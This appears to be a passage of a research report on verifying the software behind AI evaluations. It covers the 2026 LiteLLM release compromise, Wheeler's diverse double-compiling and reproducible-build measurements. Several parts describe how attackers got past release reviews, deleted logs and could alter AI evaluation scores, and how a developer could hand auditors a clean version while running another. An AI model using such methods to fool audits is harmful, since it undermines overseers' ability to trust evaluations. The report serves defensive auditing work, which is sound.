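Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a mistake on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI coding agents. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the system and found a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The token gave the attacker full control of every repository, and the attacker then used it to steal two engineers' tokens.

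LiteLLM published releases from a repository that specified where the pipeline should fetch the source. The attacker first proposed changing this location through the normal review process, but could not get the change approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and make the change. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the new location as "Berri-AI/litellm", which differs from the real "BerriAI/litellm" by one hyphen. Because the source was swapped before the build began, the pipeline ran normally on the wrong source.

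A release ordinarily needed approval from a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier the same week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the old rule might not have stopped the attack, since someone with the owner's token could have removed it. They think the attacker used the engineers' tokens to leave fewer suspicious entries in the logs.

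The package appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. About 14 minutes later, according to The Hacker News, the attacker deleted the records of the pipeline runs. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06. Jensen and Wang write that LiteLLM became aware of it shortly before 13:00. PyPI blocked the package at 13:23, a little under two hours after it appeared. Some of the malicious container images were available for longer, and the last were gone by 14:20.

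Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reported that the cloud security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000. PyTorchKR points out that this figure includes downloads by mirror sites, which keep copies of PyPI, and by automatic build systems, so it is not a count of victims. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models they could reach with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote on 26 October.

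The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for a program that did not use LiteLLM. It also installed a backdoor that let the attackers run more code. They could in principle have changed the prompts, answers or scores in any AI evaluation run on such a machine. There is no report that they did, and they seem to have wanted credentials and free use of AI models.

LiteLLM's first explanation was partly wrong. On the day of the attack, the company believed the attacker had found a GitHub token in the logs of an internal server. Two days later, Jensen and Wang traced the theft to the unrevoked key and asked readers to treat their account as authoritative. Their account is fairly credible because it is detailed and unflattering to the company, but it still comes from a supplier describing its own systems.

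### Comparing the release with its source

On the day of the attack, SafeDep, an outside security company, used hashes to compare every file in the October package's source archive with the files in LiteLLM's public repository (Singh, 2026, *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*). A configuration file in the archive had one extra line, which told the build to include an additional folder. That folder, which held the malware, was missing from the source archive, but the finished package included its contents. Neither the line nor the folder appeared in any public version of the repository.

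The comparison also produced some false leads. Four other files differed from the repository because each had gained a harmless line, but the same edits were in two earlier, clean releases. The repository's label for version 1.107.0 pointed to a set of files marked as version 1.108.0, while the package matched a set from about two hours later. A program that raised an alarm whenever a release differed from its labelled source would have flagged clean releases too, and LiteLLM's users would soon have learned to ignore it. This problem is common because many untampered builds are not reproducible.

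Singh could interpret the differences because he had the source, an earlier clean release and a reason to look. An auditor could do the same with a developer's evaluation harness if she had its repository and a few earlier builds. She would need time to account for harmless mismatches, which the developer would often be best placed to explain.

The table compares how two standard checks would have performed in each incident. An answer is marked "inferred" if it follows from how the attack worked and nobody is known to have run the check at the time.

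| Incident | What the attackers altered | Would an independent rebuild from public source have differed? | Would a signature check have passed? | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | One source file on the build server, during the build | There was no public source. A rebuild by SolarWinds on a clean machine would probably have differed (inferred) | Yes, SolarWinds had signed the update | FireEye's investigation of a break-in to its own network |
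| XZ Utils, 2024 | A build script in the release archive, with hidden code in test files | Yes from the repository, but not from the archive under the same build procedure (inferred) | Yes, Jia Tan had signed the archive | Freund's curiosity about slow logins |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | The packages on PyPI, which the attackers uploaded directly | Yes (inferred) | There was probably no pipeline signature to check (inferred) | A bug in the malware that crashed machines |
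| LiteLLM, October 2026 | The location from which the pipeline fetched the source | Yes (inferred from Singh's comparison of the files) | Yes, the official pipeline had signed the release | A report by a researcher at Upwind |

Checking signatures would not have stopped three of the four attacks, because the malicious releases carried genuine signatures from SolarWinds, Jia Tan and LiteLLM's pipeline. Signatures on AI models have the same limit.

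LiteLLM replaced its signing key two days after the October attack, and in November it moved to "keyless" signatures, which rely on the identity of the build pipeline instead of a stored key. This removes a key that attackers could steal, but it would probably not have stopped the October attack by itself, because the attacker used the genuine pipeline. An attestation that names the source repository would be a better defence, provided that someone checks the name closely enough to notice a difference as small as an extra hyphen.

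In principle, rebuilding seems a better check than signing. It would have revealed a difference in all three open-source cases, provided the rebuilder started from the real repository and not from an archive or location the attackers had chosen. But no routine rebuild uncovered any of the four attacks. Slow logins and crashing machines exposed two of them, and a break-in at a customer exposed another. It is less clear how Upwind's researcher first noticed the October release.

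A rebuild can also come too late to protect users. Both malicious LiteLLM releases were downloaded tens of thousands of times within a couple of hours, so a rebuild would have protected only people who waited for its result before installing. Auditors can wait more easily than most users because they rarely need the newest version of a library. An auditor who had used only releases more than a day old would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks. The same delay would not have helped against SolarWinds, where the backdoor lasted for months, or XZ Utils, where it lasted for weeks.

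### Attacks on suppliers and deception by suppliers

In the SolarWinds and LiteLLM cases, outsiders attacked the supplier, and the supplier helped investigate once it learned of the attack. Both cases are good evidence that a product can be malicious even when its repository is clean and its signature is valid. There is no sign that either supplier meant to deceive anyone, so the cases are not evidence that suppliers deceive their auditors.

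XZ Utils is harder to classify, but it is probably best described as an infiltration. Jia Tan was one of the project's maintainers, so from a user's point of view the supplier itself had published an archive that did not match its repository. But Lasse Collin, the original maintainer, knew nothing about it and helped to clean up afterwards. The case still shows what a dishonest supplier could do by ordinary means, because Jia Tan was able to prepare releases without stealing a key or breaking into a server.

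An AI developer that set out to mislead an auditor would have an easier task than any of these attackers, who put much of their effort into hiding from the supplier's own staff. Sunspot restored the original file so SolarWinds' programmers would not see the change, and the LiteLLM attacker deleted records and spread the work over several accounts. A developer's management could authorise the altered version, keep it in a private repository, and prepare a cleaner one for the auditor.

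## Diverse double-compiling: the proof and the demonstrations

Diverse double-compiling (DDC) is meant to expose a backdoor like Thompson's, which survives when a compiler rebuilds itself. The verifier compiles the compiler's source code twice, first with an unrelated compiler and then with the result. The programmer Henry Spencer posted the idea in a few sentences in 1998. Wheeler named and tested it in a 2005 conference paper, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, and his 2009 dissertation added a proof and larger tests.

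Earlier proposals also used another compiler, but only to let defenders build a clean copy for themselves. In DDC, the final file should be bit-for-bit identical to the compiler that people already use. Wheeler points out that this lets an outsider check a compiler after its release, without any change to how the supplier makes or distributes it.

### The procedure

In the notation of Wheeler's dissertation, *c* marks an executable and *s* marks source:

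- cA is the compiler under test, which may be subverted.
- sA is the source that cA supposedly came from.
- sP is the source of the parent, the compiler that supposedly turned sA into cA. The parent's executable is cP.
- cT is the trusted second compiler, which must be able to compile sP.

The verifier then takes three steps:

1. Compile sP with cT. Call the result stage1.
2. Compile sA with stage1. Call the result stage2.
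3. Compare stage2 with cA, bit for bit.

If c(s, k) is the result of compiling source s with compiler k, then stage2 = c(sA, c(sP, cT)). The parent is often an older version of the same compiler. Many compilers compile themselves, in which case sP and sA are the same and the verifier compiles one source twice. The 2005 paper covered only this case.

Wheeler recommends a preliminary test, the regeneration check, in which the verifier repeats the supplier's own build with the supplier's own compiler to see whether it reproduces cA. If the check fails, the verifier doesn't know enough about the original build, and DDC will fail too. A subverted compiler can pass the check, so passing is not evidence that the compiler is free of subversion.

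DDC ends in an identical file even though two compilers normally produce different machine code from the same source. Wheeler explains this with a short C program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two C compilers will almost certainly turn it into different executables, but both executables will print 4. In DDC, the program is the parent compiler, and its output is another executable. cP and stage1 are different translations of sP, possibly for different processors, but they should still produce the same output when they compile sA. The output of stage1 is stage2, and the output of cP was cA if the supplier's account is true, so stage2 and cA should be identical.

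This works only if the language fully determines what the parent does. Wheeler gives the example of a program that reads a whole number and adds one. Every correct C compiler will produce an executable that prints 6 when given 5, but the executables may print different results when given 2,147,483,648, because the C standard guarantees only that ordinary integers can hold 16-bit values. The parent's source may contain code whose results vary in this way, as long as the variation doesn't affect the compilation of sA.

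Comparing two executables bit for bit is easy. A verifier might prefer to check whether they do the same thing, since the files would then not need to be identical, but no program can decide this in general, and it is often hard even in special cases.

### A worked example

Wheeler tested DDC on two small Lisp compilers written by the computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk, one clean and one subverted. Both translate Lisp into instructions for a simple simulated machine, and both correctly compile ordinary programs, such as one that calculates factorials. The subverted compiler miscompiles two programs. It changes what a program called login does, and it compiles the clean compiler's source into a copy of itself.

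Wheeler's login program only returns the words "this is the correct login". He used GNU Clisp, an unrelated implementation of Lisp, as the trusted compiler. The compiler under test is its own parent, so sP and sA are both the clean source.

| Step | With the clean compiler as cA | With the subverted compiler as cA |
|---|---|---|
| cA compiles login | The result returns "this is the correct login" | The result returns "this is the incorrect login" |
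| cA compiles sA (regeneration check) | An exact copy of cA | An exact copy of cA |
| Clisp compiles sP | stage1, a working compiler in Clisp's own form | The same stage1 |
| stage1 compiles sA | stage2, a file of 59 lines | The same stage2 |
| Compare stage2 with cA | Identical | Different, because cA has 328 lines |

The subverted compiler is not used to make stage2, so stage2 is the same in both columns. Both compilers would have passed the regeneration check.

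The subverted file matches stage2 for the first 54 lines. It then has three routines that stage2 lacks. Two of these contain the source of login and of the clean compiler, so that the subverted compiler can recognise those programs. The routine that compiles whole programs also differs. Wheeler could tell at once that this was malicious, because a compiler has no good reason to look for a program called login. In a compiler with millions of bytes of machine code, a verifier might find a difference but be unable to tell its purpose.

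### The theorem and its assumptions

Wheeler's main theorem is that if stage2 is identical to cA and certain assumptions hold, then cA exactly corresponds to sA, meaning that cA does exactly what sA specifies.

The trusted compiler translates sP correctly, so stage1 behaves as sP specifies. A compiler that behaves as sP specifies will translate sA correctly, so stage2 exactly corresponds to sA. If cA is the same file as stage2, then cA also exactly corresponds to sA.

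The supplier's parent executable, cP, does not appear in this argument, so a verifier who gets a match doesn't need to believe the supplier's account of which machine or compiler produced cA. She still needs the parent's source and has to review it along with sA.

The theorem would be of little use if uncorrupted compilers rarely passed the test. Wheeler therefore proved separately that stage2 and cA are identical if the supplier built cA as claimed with an uncorrupted parent and some further assumptions hold. A third proof covers the common case in which an earlier "grandparent" compiler built the parent. It shows that the parent's executable matches its source if the grandparent translated that source correctly.

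Apart from definitions of terms like "compile", the assumptions come down to six.

| Assumption | What goes wrong if it is false |
|---|---|
| cT translates sP correctly | A bug in cT that affects the result will usually cause a mismatch. If cT inserts the same hidden code that cA contains, the files match and the backdoor goes unnoticed |
| sP describes a compiler that translates sA correctly | A mistake or backdoor in the parent's source can enter both files, so they match but do not do what sA specifies |
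| The verifier really carried out the steps, and cA is the file that people run | A match is worthless. A subverted operating system could, for example, hand over a clean file for testing and run another |
| The parent gives the same output every time, on every machine involved, when it compiles sA | An honest compiler fails the test |
| The supplier's cP matches sP | The files will usually differ, either because of a backdoor in cP or because of an ordinary bug in the compiler that built it |
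| The supplier made cA from sA with cP, in the way it described | The files will usually differ, either because someone replaced cA or because the supplier forgot to mention a build setting |

The main theorem does not depend on the last three assumptions in the table, so a compiler whose output varies from run to run can cause a false alarm but cannot help a subverted compiler pass. A match is therefore strong evidence if the verifier controlled her own side of the test. After a mismatch, she knows only that at least one assumption is false, and finding out which may take a long time.

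Wheeler wrote the assumptions in first-order logic and used a program called Prover9 to find the proofs. A separate program, Ivy, confirmed every step, and Ivy itself has a machine-checked proof of soundness. Because contradictory assumptions can be used to prove anything, Wheeler also checked that the assumptions were consistent. For each proof, a program called Mace4 found a simple model that satisfied all the assumptions, which shows that they don't contradict one another.

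This makes a mistake in the logic very unlikely. But the proofs cannot show that the assumptions hold on a particular computer, or that a particular second compiler can be trusted. Wheeler acknowledges this. If nobody has proved that the second compiler and its environment are sound, he compares passing the test to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one.

A match also doesn't show that the source is harmless. If someone writes a backdoor into sA, an honest compiler will carry it into both cA and stage2. Wheeler claims that DDC makes it meaningful to review the source, which is much easier to read than machine code. Reviewers can still miss malicious code. Wheeler mentions contests for writing malicious code that looks innocent, and a 2003 attempt to slip a backdoor into Linux with two lines that used "=" where a reader would expect "==". The project's version-control tools flagged the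 change at once, and the developers then recognised it as an attack.

### What "trusted" requires

The second compiler only has to be trusted, which for Wheeler means there is justified confidence that it contains no hidden code that would affect the two compilations in the test. It can still have bugs, or even be malicious towards other programs. Wheeler distinguishes this from being trustworthy, which requires evidence that the trust is deserved. DDC doesn't provide that evidence, so the verifier has to get it elsewhere.

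*Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (2025) lists as a limitation DDC's assumption that at least one trusted compiler exists. A verifier could use DDC to check that trusted compiler, but this would require another, and so on. Similarly, the paper points out that CompCert, a C compiler, has strong guarantees that it translates programs correctly, but that these do not settle whether to trust CompCert's own executable.

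The objection is correct, but I would not go so far as to say that DDC needs one wholly honest compiler. DDC gives a false match only if the second compiler inserts hidden code that produces exactly the file under test. To avoid detection, an attacker has to subvert both compilers in matching ways. Wheeler adds that the defender can choose the second compiler after the attack. The defender can also repeat the test with several compilers, write a new one, or keep the choice secret.

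Another worry is that independent programs often share mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in an experiment that programs written separately to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs. Correlated errors also make a second audit less useful when it resembles the first. Wheeler replies that although two programmers may well misread the same difficult passage, two compilers are extremely unlikely to acquire the same self-reproducing backdoor by accident. This seems right for backdoors, but the problem remains for ordinary bugs, because both compilers could mistranslate the source in the same way and produce a match.

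The main danger is that a single attack could have reached both compilers, if one contains code from the other or was used to build it. Wheeler therefore looks for a second compiler with separate source code, preferably one that has never passed through the compiler under test. An old compiler is useful if the verifier can show that her copy is really old, because its developers could hardly have prepared it to attack a program that did not yet exist. A different operating system or processor helps too. The verifier can also rewrite the source without changing its meaning, for example by renaming variables, so that hidden code is less likely to recognise it.

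An auditor loses much of the advantage that Wheeler describes if the developer supplies the second compiler or learns long in advance which one the auditor will use.

The verifier doesn't use the trusted compiler for everything because, Wheeler says, it may be slow, expensive or missing features that ordinary users need. More importantly, if it were used for everything, everyone would depend on that compiler alone, and an attacker would only have to subvert it.

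Finding a second compiler can also be difficult. Wheeler points out that it has to compile only one program, the parent, and that its speed doesn't matter. A verifier can adapt an existing compiler or write a simple one. This makes the task manageable in principle, but his own tests show that adapting an existing compiler can take a lot of work.

### Tiny C

Before 2005, no public evidence existed that anyone had carried out DDC. Wheeler began with the Tiny C Compiler (tcc), which is small, fast and open source. He built version 0.9.22 through a chain of earlier versions and treated it as the compiler under test. He used GCC, the standard compiler on most Linux systems, as the trusted compiler.

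At first the files did not match, and after much effort Wheeler traced this to two faults in tcc. One was that tcc incorrectly compiled the part of its own source that checks whether a number fits in one byte or needs four. As a result, a copy of tcc built by tcc sometimes chose a six-byte instruction where a copy built by GCC chose a three-byte one. The two instructions do the same thing, so users would have had no reason to notice. The tcc project had already listed the bug as a known defect, but Wheeler discovered the listing only after he had tracked the bug down.

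The other fault involved 10-byte numbers that tcc stored in 12 bytes. It never set the last two bytes, so they contained whatever was already in memory. These bytes had no effect on how programs ran, but they made the files differ. Wheeler also had to avoid comparing a library in a format that records the time of compilation.

After he changed the source to work around the two faults, the files matched exactly. He then reviewed the changes to confirm that they contained nothing malicious, and used the checked version to work out what the executable of the unmodified tcc should be.

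This was a fair test of whether the procedure works, but weak evidence that tcc was clean, because GCC had also compiled the earliest version of tcc in the chain. If GCC had inserted a backdoor into tcc, both files that Wheeler compared could have contained it.

### GCC

Wheeler also tested diverse double-compiling on GCC, a large, widely used compiler. He and a colleague, Aaron Hatcher, first hoped to check the copy that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution. They could not recreate it, even with help from an engineer at Red Hat, because the Fedora project had not recorded all the necessary build details. Wheeler therefore built his own copy of GCC's C compiler, version 3.0.4, on Fedora 9.

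Wheeler's trusted compiler was version 11.0 of Intel's icc, a more independent choice than in the tcc test. Intel is a separate company, and icc was unlikely to contain much of GCC's source, because using it in a proprietary product would have breached GCC's licence. Wheeler chose such an old version of GCC partly because icc could not easily compile three newer versions he tried.

Wheeler ran into several ordinary problems. The finished compiler contained the name of the directory in which he had built it, so he had to use the same directory name for the DDC build. GCC's build instructions used an outdated form of a standard command. The hardest problem involved a library called libiberty. Each stage of the build copied this library from the previous stage, although according to GCC's documentation each stage recompiled the whole compiler. The finished executable therefore contained code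 from two different compilers. Wheeler describes finding this cause as extremely time-consuming.

After he corrected the build process for both sides of the comparison, all seven files of the compiler matched. The largest, the main C compiler, was 6,247,750 bytes.

The GCC test is good evidence that DDC can work on a large compiler, but it also suggests that an auditor could find DDC hard to use. Nobody had tampered with anything, but Wheeler still got two files that differed at first, as he would have with a subverted compiler. An auditor in this position would probably have to ask the developer to explain the difference. She would then need to test the explanation, as Wheeler did by changing the build and running it again.

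In both tests, Wheeler himself had built the compiler that passed, so the tests don't show how often a compiler would pass as shipped by its supplier. The failed attempt on Fedora's GCC suggests that many shipped compilers would have failed at the time for lack of records.

### Tools around the compiler

The GCC test did not check the assembler, the linker, the standard C library or the operating system, because it treated them as outside the compiler. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* that a build tool other than the compiler can carry a self-reproducing compromise, so checking only the compiler is not enough.

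Wheeler anticipated this problem. He widens the definition of "compiler" to include every program the verifier doubts, which can include the operating system. The proof still applies, but the verifier then has to obtain and review the source of all those programs. He left rebuilding a whole operating system to future work.

A verifier also has to repeat the test. Wheeler describes a case in which malicious code appears in the source of one release and is gone from the source of the next, but remains in the next release's executable because the bad release compiled it. Someone who had checked only the old version and then read the newest source would miss it. Wheeler advises running DDC on every release before using it as a compiler or, if that is impractical, at unpredictable intervals.

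### Subverted hardware

A verifier who has checked all the software still has to trust the processor. Wheeler suggests running DDC on a different kind of processor from the one used for the original build, since hidden code designed for one kind may not work on another. This helps against hardware that tampered with the build, but not against a subverted chip that later runs the finished program.

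Wheeler thinks that DDC could in principle extend to chip manufacturing, to detect design tools or machines that pass a hidden flaw on to later chips. The verifier would need a way to tell whether two chips are equal. Electron microscopes might help, but real chips have many small, harmless defects, so untampered chips could fail the comparison. The verifier would also need to know exactly what should be on the chip, and contracts often prevent even its designers from seeing the detailed layout of parts they have licensed.

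Wheeler has since updated his website with reasons for both worry and hope about hardware. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a sabotaged processor called A2. The malicious addition could be as small as one logic gate, and a single employee at a chip factory could have planted it. In 2019, researchers in Switzerland and the United States reported an X-ray technique that might eventually map a whole chip without damaging it. Wheeler's published demonstrations of DDC, however, cover only software.

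### GNU Mes and later uses

The best-known use of DDC by others concerns GNU Mes, a small C compiler and interpreter used early in building a complete system from source. GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes one such build, which starts from a 357-byte program. If Mes were subverted, everything built from it could be too.

Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible bootstrap of Mes C compiler* (2019) reports a comparison made at a meeting in Marrakesh. Developers of three Linux distributions (GNU Guix, Nix and Debian) each built Mes with a different major version of GCC, then used that copy to build Mes again. The three final files were bit-for-bit identical. Work after the meeting produced the same file using tcc.

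Wheeler learned of this the following year and confirmed that it was a true application of DDC. In *GNU Mes rebuild is definitely an application of DDC!* (2020), Cascadian, a member of the Reproducible Builds project, quotes Wheeler's remark that the compilers were not as diverse as one might like, and agrees. All three distributions used GCC, and Wheeler adds that they shared many other components, including the Linux kernel and a standard library. A backdoor present in GCC for long enough could have affected all three builds in the same way. The tcc result may be stronger evidence, but Wheeler describes the published details as sketchy.

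Reproducible Builds called the work "early steps" and planned to try Clang and Microsoft's C compiler, which would have been much better checks. In November 2023, in the thread *GNU Mes 0.25 released*, Cascadian still described a build process that includes DDC as something to look forward to in the long term.

Wheeler believes the Mes comparison was the first publicly acknowledged use of DDC on an executable, apart from his own uses. He also lists a 2023 master's thesis from KTH in Stockholm, in which Niklas Rosencrantz carried out a trusting-trust attack in a case study of a hypothetical Bitcoin theft and then applied DDC as the defence. These are few uses for a method that has been public since 2005. The rarity of self-reproducing backdoors may partly explain this, and the work Wheeler had to put into GCC probably discouraged people too.

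### How well DDC fits AI software

None of the uses described above involved a GPU compiler or a machine-learning framework. Whether DDC could help in an AI audit therefore depends on how well such software meets DDC's assumptions.

AI training often gives different results from run to run, but this does not violate DDC's assumption about repeatable output, because DDC does not run any training. A GPU compiler is usually an ordinary program, written mostly in C++, that runs on a conventional processor and produces code for the GPU. DDC needs the C++ compiler that built the GPU compiler to give the same output every time. Wheeler similarly notes that the unpredictable timing of modern processors does no harm as long as the compiler's output stays the same.

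Some machine-learning compilers produce different output from run to run. For instance, they may time several versions of a GPU routine and keep whichever is fastest on that run. This would make two builds of the GPU code harder to compare, but it would not by itself affect a DDC test of the compiler, because the test compares the compiler's own executable and never has to run it.

DDC also does not need a second compiler for GPU code. The trusted compiler has to compile the source of the parent, which in this case is a C++ compiler, and several independent C++ compilers exist. Getting one of them to compile that source might still take a good deal of work, as it did with icc and GCC. Much of a framework such as PyTorch runs through the Python interpreter, and Wheeler notes that DDC applies to compiled interpreters too. He also points out that the second compiler has to support only the features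 that the parent compiler uses, usually a small part of the language, so the size of modern frameworks need not be an obstacle.

Access to the source is a much bigger problem, because a verifier cannot begin DDC without it. AMD publishes the source of its GPU compiler. NVIDIA, whose chips most AI developers use, has long distributed the last stage of its compiler and important libraries of ready-made GPU routines only in compiled form. Google publishes much of XLA, the compiler for its TPU chips, but has withheld some parts specific to those chips. An AI developer that rents or buys the chips cannot provide the missing source, however cooperative it is, because the code belongs to the chipmaker.

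Wheeler suggests a way round this for proprietary software. A trusted organisation, such as a government agency, could receive the source in confidence, run DDC, and publish the hashes of the executables that passed. Auditors could then compare the hash of the compiler on a developer's machines with the published hashes. The chip maker would have to cooperate, and auditors would have to trust the organisation's review of source they could not read themselves.

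When the compiler comes from a chip maker, an auditor who is mainly worried about the AI developer can get her own copy from the chip maker and compare the hashes, which is simpler than DDC. This would show whether the developer had altered the compiler, but not whether the chip maker had shipped a subverted one. DDC is more relevant when the developer wrote or modified the compiler. OpenAI, for example, develops Triton, a language and compiler for GPU routines, and large developers may have private versions of such tools. Such developers have the source and could give it to an auditor, but she would still need a complete record of the build, which Wheeler could not get for Fedora's GCC.

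Even a successful test would not address most of the publicly known compiler problems that have affected AI systems. For example, a TPU compiler bug affected Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 in 2025. If the mistake was in the compiler's source, as seems likely, a correct build of the compiler would contain it too, and DDC would have found a match despite the bug.

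## Reproducible builds in deployed software: what the measurements show

Wheeler gave up on checking Fedora's copy of GCC because he could not recreate the file that Fedora had shipped. The Reproducible Builds project works on this problem. It began in 2014, aiming to make all of Debian, a large Linux distribution, reproducible. This project and others have measured how often an honest rebuild gives the same file. An auditor needs this rate to judge how much a mismatch should worry her.

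### Why two builds of the same source differ

Two builds of the same source can differ because a build picks up details of the machine it runs on or performs steps in an order that changes from run to run. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, call timestamps by far the biggest cause of differences. A C program can contain a marker that the compiler replaces with the current date, and many tools write the date into manuals. Lamb and Zacchiroli prefer to leave dates out, since they don't show which version of the software someone built. If a file format requires a date, build tools can take it from a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which usually holds the date of the last change to the source.

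Compilers also record the folder where the build took place, which was one of Wheeler's problems with GCC. GCC now has options that shorten the recorded path so that it no longer depends on where each person keeps the source.

File order can also make builds differ, because an operating system may list the files in a folder in any order. PikePDF, a library for handling PDF files, joined its compiled files in the order the system returned them, so two machines could produce different libraries from the same source. Sorting the list first fixes this. Archives can differ too because they store each file's owner and date, which build tools can overwrite with fixed values.

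Builds that run several jobs at once may save the results in the order the jobs finish, and some programming languages return table entries in arbitrary order. Programmers can sort the results in both cases, and can give any random-number generator a fixed starting value. Unused memory can hold leftover data, as in Wheeler's test of Tiny C, so programmers can fill it with zeros.

The Bitcoin and Tor projects at first avoided many of these problems by building in a sealed environment that looked the same on every machine. Lamb and Zacchiroli prefer to repair the tools. They point out that sealed environments make builds slower and restrict developers' choice of tools, and that most of them can't fix random ordering.

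Each repair is usually small, but there are a lot of them. Reproducible Builds has catalogued 431 distinct issues in Debian packages.

### Test builds and shipped packages

Debian has two services that measure different aspects of reproducibility. The older one builds each package twice under conditions that differ as much as possible. Lamb and Zacchiroli describe more than 30 variations. For example, the second build runs with its clock 18 months ahead, under a different machine name and language, and with files listed in reverse order. A package passes if both builds give the same result.

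Neither of these builds is the file that Debian's users install. If an attacker had altered the shipped file on Debian's build server, as happened at SolarWinds, the package could still pass the test.

The newer service, which Levsen (2026) presented in *reproduce.debian.net* at a Debian conference in May, starts from the shipped package. When Debian builds a package, it records the exact versions of the source, compiler and libraries in a .buildinfo file. The service recreates those conditions, builds the package again and compares the result with the copy on Debian's download server. In *Re: bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) says this is the test that matters to users, who want to know whether others can reproduce the files they run, although he notes that some people call it the easy test because it doesn't vary the conditions.

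An auditor should ask whether anyone outside the developer's company has reproduced a build of its evaluation harness, because a developer can truthfully call its builds reproducible even if no outsider has ever reproduced one.

### Checking the 96.9% figure for Debian

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, October 2026) cites a reproducibility rate of about 96.9% for Debian 12 (bookworm) on amd64, the standard 64-bit processors from Intel and AMD. Reproducible Builds gives the same figure on its page, where 33,222 of 34,288 source packages pass.

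Of the other 1,066 packages, 697 (2.0% of all packages) differed between the two builds, and 256 failed to build. The remaining 113 ran out of time, were not meant for this kind of processor, or were on a list of packages that the project does not test. Among packages that built successfully both times, about 97.9% matched.

The figure is correct, and Liu and Tsai accurately describe it as a result of rebuild tests. But it comes from the older service, so it is not the share of shipped packages that someone has reproduced. The newer service covers Debian only from version 13 (trixie) onwards, so it has no equivalent figure for bookworm (version 12).

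For Debian 13 on amd64, Reproducible Builds reports a reproducibility rate of 96.9% in the double-build test, while Levsen reports 95.6% for shipped packages. These figures are not quite comparable, because Levsen separately counts packages that work on any processor, and only 91.7% of those matched. Security updates did worse, at 82.7% on amd64, although only 15 source packages were responsible. This could matter to an auditor, who would normally want the latest security updates on her machines.

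Some important packages fail to build reproducibly. Reproducible Builds' *Packages in trixie/amd64 tested in the last 24h for build reproducibility* lists Python 3.13 and the container program Docker among those whose two builds differed. Reproducible Builds' *rustc* page shows the same result for Debian 13's copy of the Rust compiler in August 2025. The tests use deliberately awkward conditions, and there is no reason to think that anyone tampered with the programs. Levsen jokes in his slides that the unexplained differences might include backdoors. He can't rule this out, because a backdoor would not stand out in a package whose builds never match.

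Debian has started to enforce reproducibility. Since 9 May 2026, its software has kept new packages out of the next release if the newer service cannot reproduce them. It also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Gevers expects some exceptions, and packages that were already unreproducible can stay for now.

### Who does the rebuilding

Lamb and Zacchiroli imagine a loose community of builders who each publish the hashes of their builds. A user would compare her download's hash with the published ones and, if those disagreed with each other, might trust the majority. An attacker would then have to take over at least half of the builders.

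Levsen counts only five or six rebuilding services for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. He appeals for more, asking his audience, "do you really want to put all your trust in me". These services all use the same program, rebuilderd, so a fault in it could affect them all. No public log exists yet for comparing their results.

Users can already check their own computers for unreproducible packages. Levsen shows the output of a tool that found 60 among the 2,268 packages on one machine. Debian (2026) also lists an add-on for its package installer, apt, that appears to let users require a minimum number of matching rebuilds before they install a package.

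Most of these rebuilds start from the archive that the software's authors released, so they would have reproduced the XZ Utils backdoor. In December 2025, Reproducible Builds (2025) announced a service by the Debian developer Lucas Nussbaum that tries to regenerate those archives too.

### Rates for other software

Debian's results are unusually good. The table gives the share of all attempted packages that were reproduced identically, so failed builds generally lower the share.

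| Software | Date | Processor | Comparison | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 12 | 2026 | amd64 | Two test builds under different conditions | 96.9% |
| Debian 13 | May 2026 | amd64 | Shipped packages with rebuilds | 95.6% |
| Next Debian release (forky) | May 2026 | amd64 and arm64 | Shipped packages with rebuilds | 97.2% and 97.7% |
| Nix packages, used by NixOS | Versions from 2017 to 2023 | amd64 | Official packages with rebuilds | 69% to 91% |
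| F-Droid Android apps | Versions from 2018 to 2026 | Android devices | Apps that had once matched, with later rebuilds | About 78% |
| Python packages without compiled parts | Releases listed in May 2026 | Any | Published packages with rebuilds | About 10% to 11% |

The Nix figures come from a 2025 paper by Julien Malka, Stefano Zacchiroli and Théo Zimmermann, who rebuilt 709,816 packages from old versions of the collection. The reproducibility rate tended to rise over time. More than 99% of the packages could still be built, probably because Nix, the package manager behind NixOS, requires a description of everything that goes into a build.

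F-Droid distributes open-source Android apps and tests whether they are reproducible when it publishes them. Denise Nanni and colleagues later tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had passed this test (summarised in Reproducible Builds, 2026). They succeeded for 83%, and 94% of those were still identical to the published versions. Most of the failed builds depended on something that was no longer available. An auditor who may want to repeat a build in two years should therefore keep copies of all its dependencies, as well as the source and a list of versions.

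The Python figures are the most relevant to AI. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) took 12,180 releases of popular PyPI packages, excluded 1,731 that contained compiled parts, and tried to rebuild the other 10,449 with two automatic tools. Macaron built 68.0% of them and oss-rebuild built 56.5%. Only 15.4% of macaron's rebuilds and 19.1% of oss-rebuild's were identical to the published package.

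These packages contain no compiled code, so they ought to be easier to reproduce than most of Debian. The likely reason they aren't is that Debian builds its own packages and records how, while PyPI accepts packages that their authors have built in many different ways. The rebuilding tools therefore have to infer the right source and build settings. For version 1.5.2 of the package freezegun, macaron chose source code from just before the version number changed, and so built 1.5.1.

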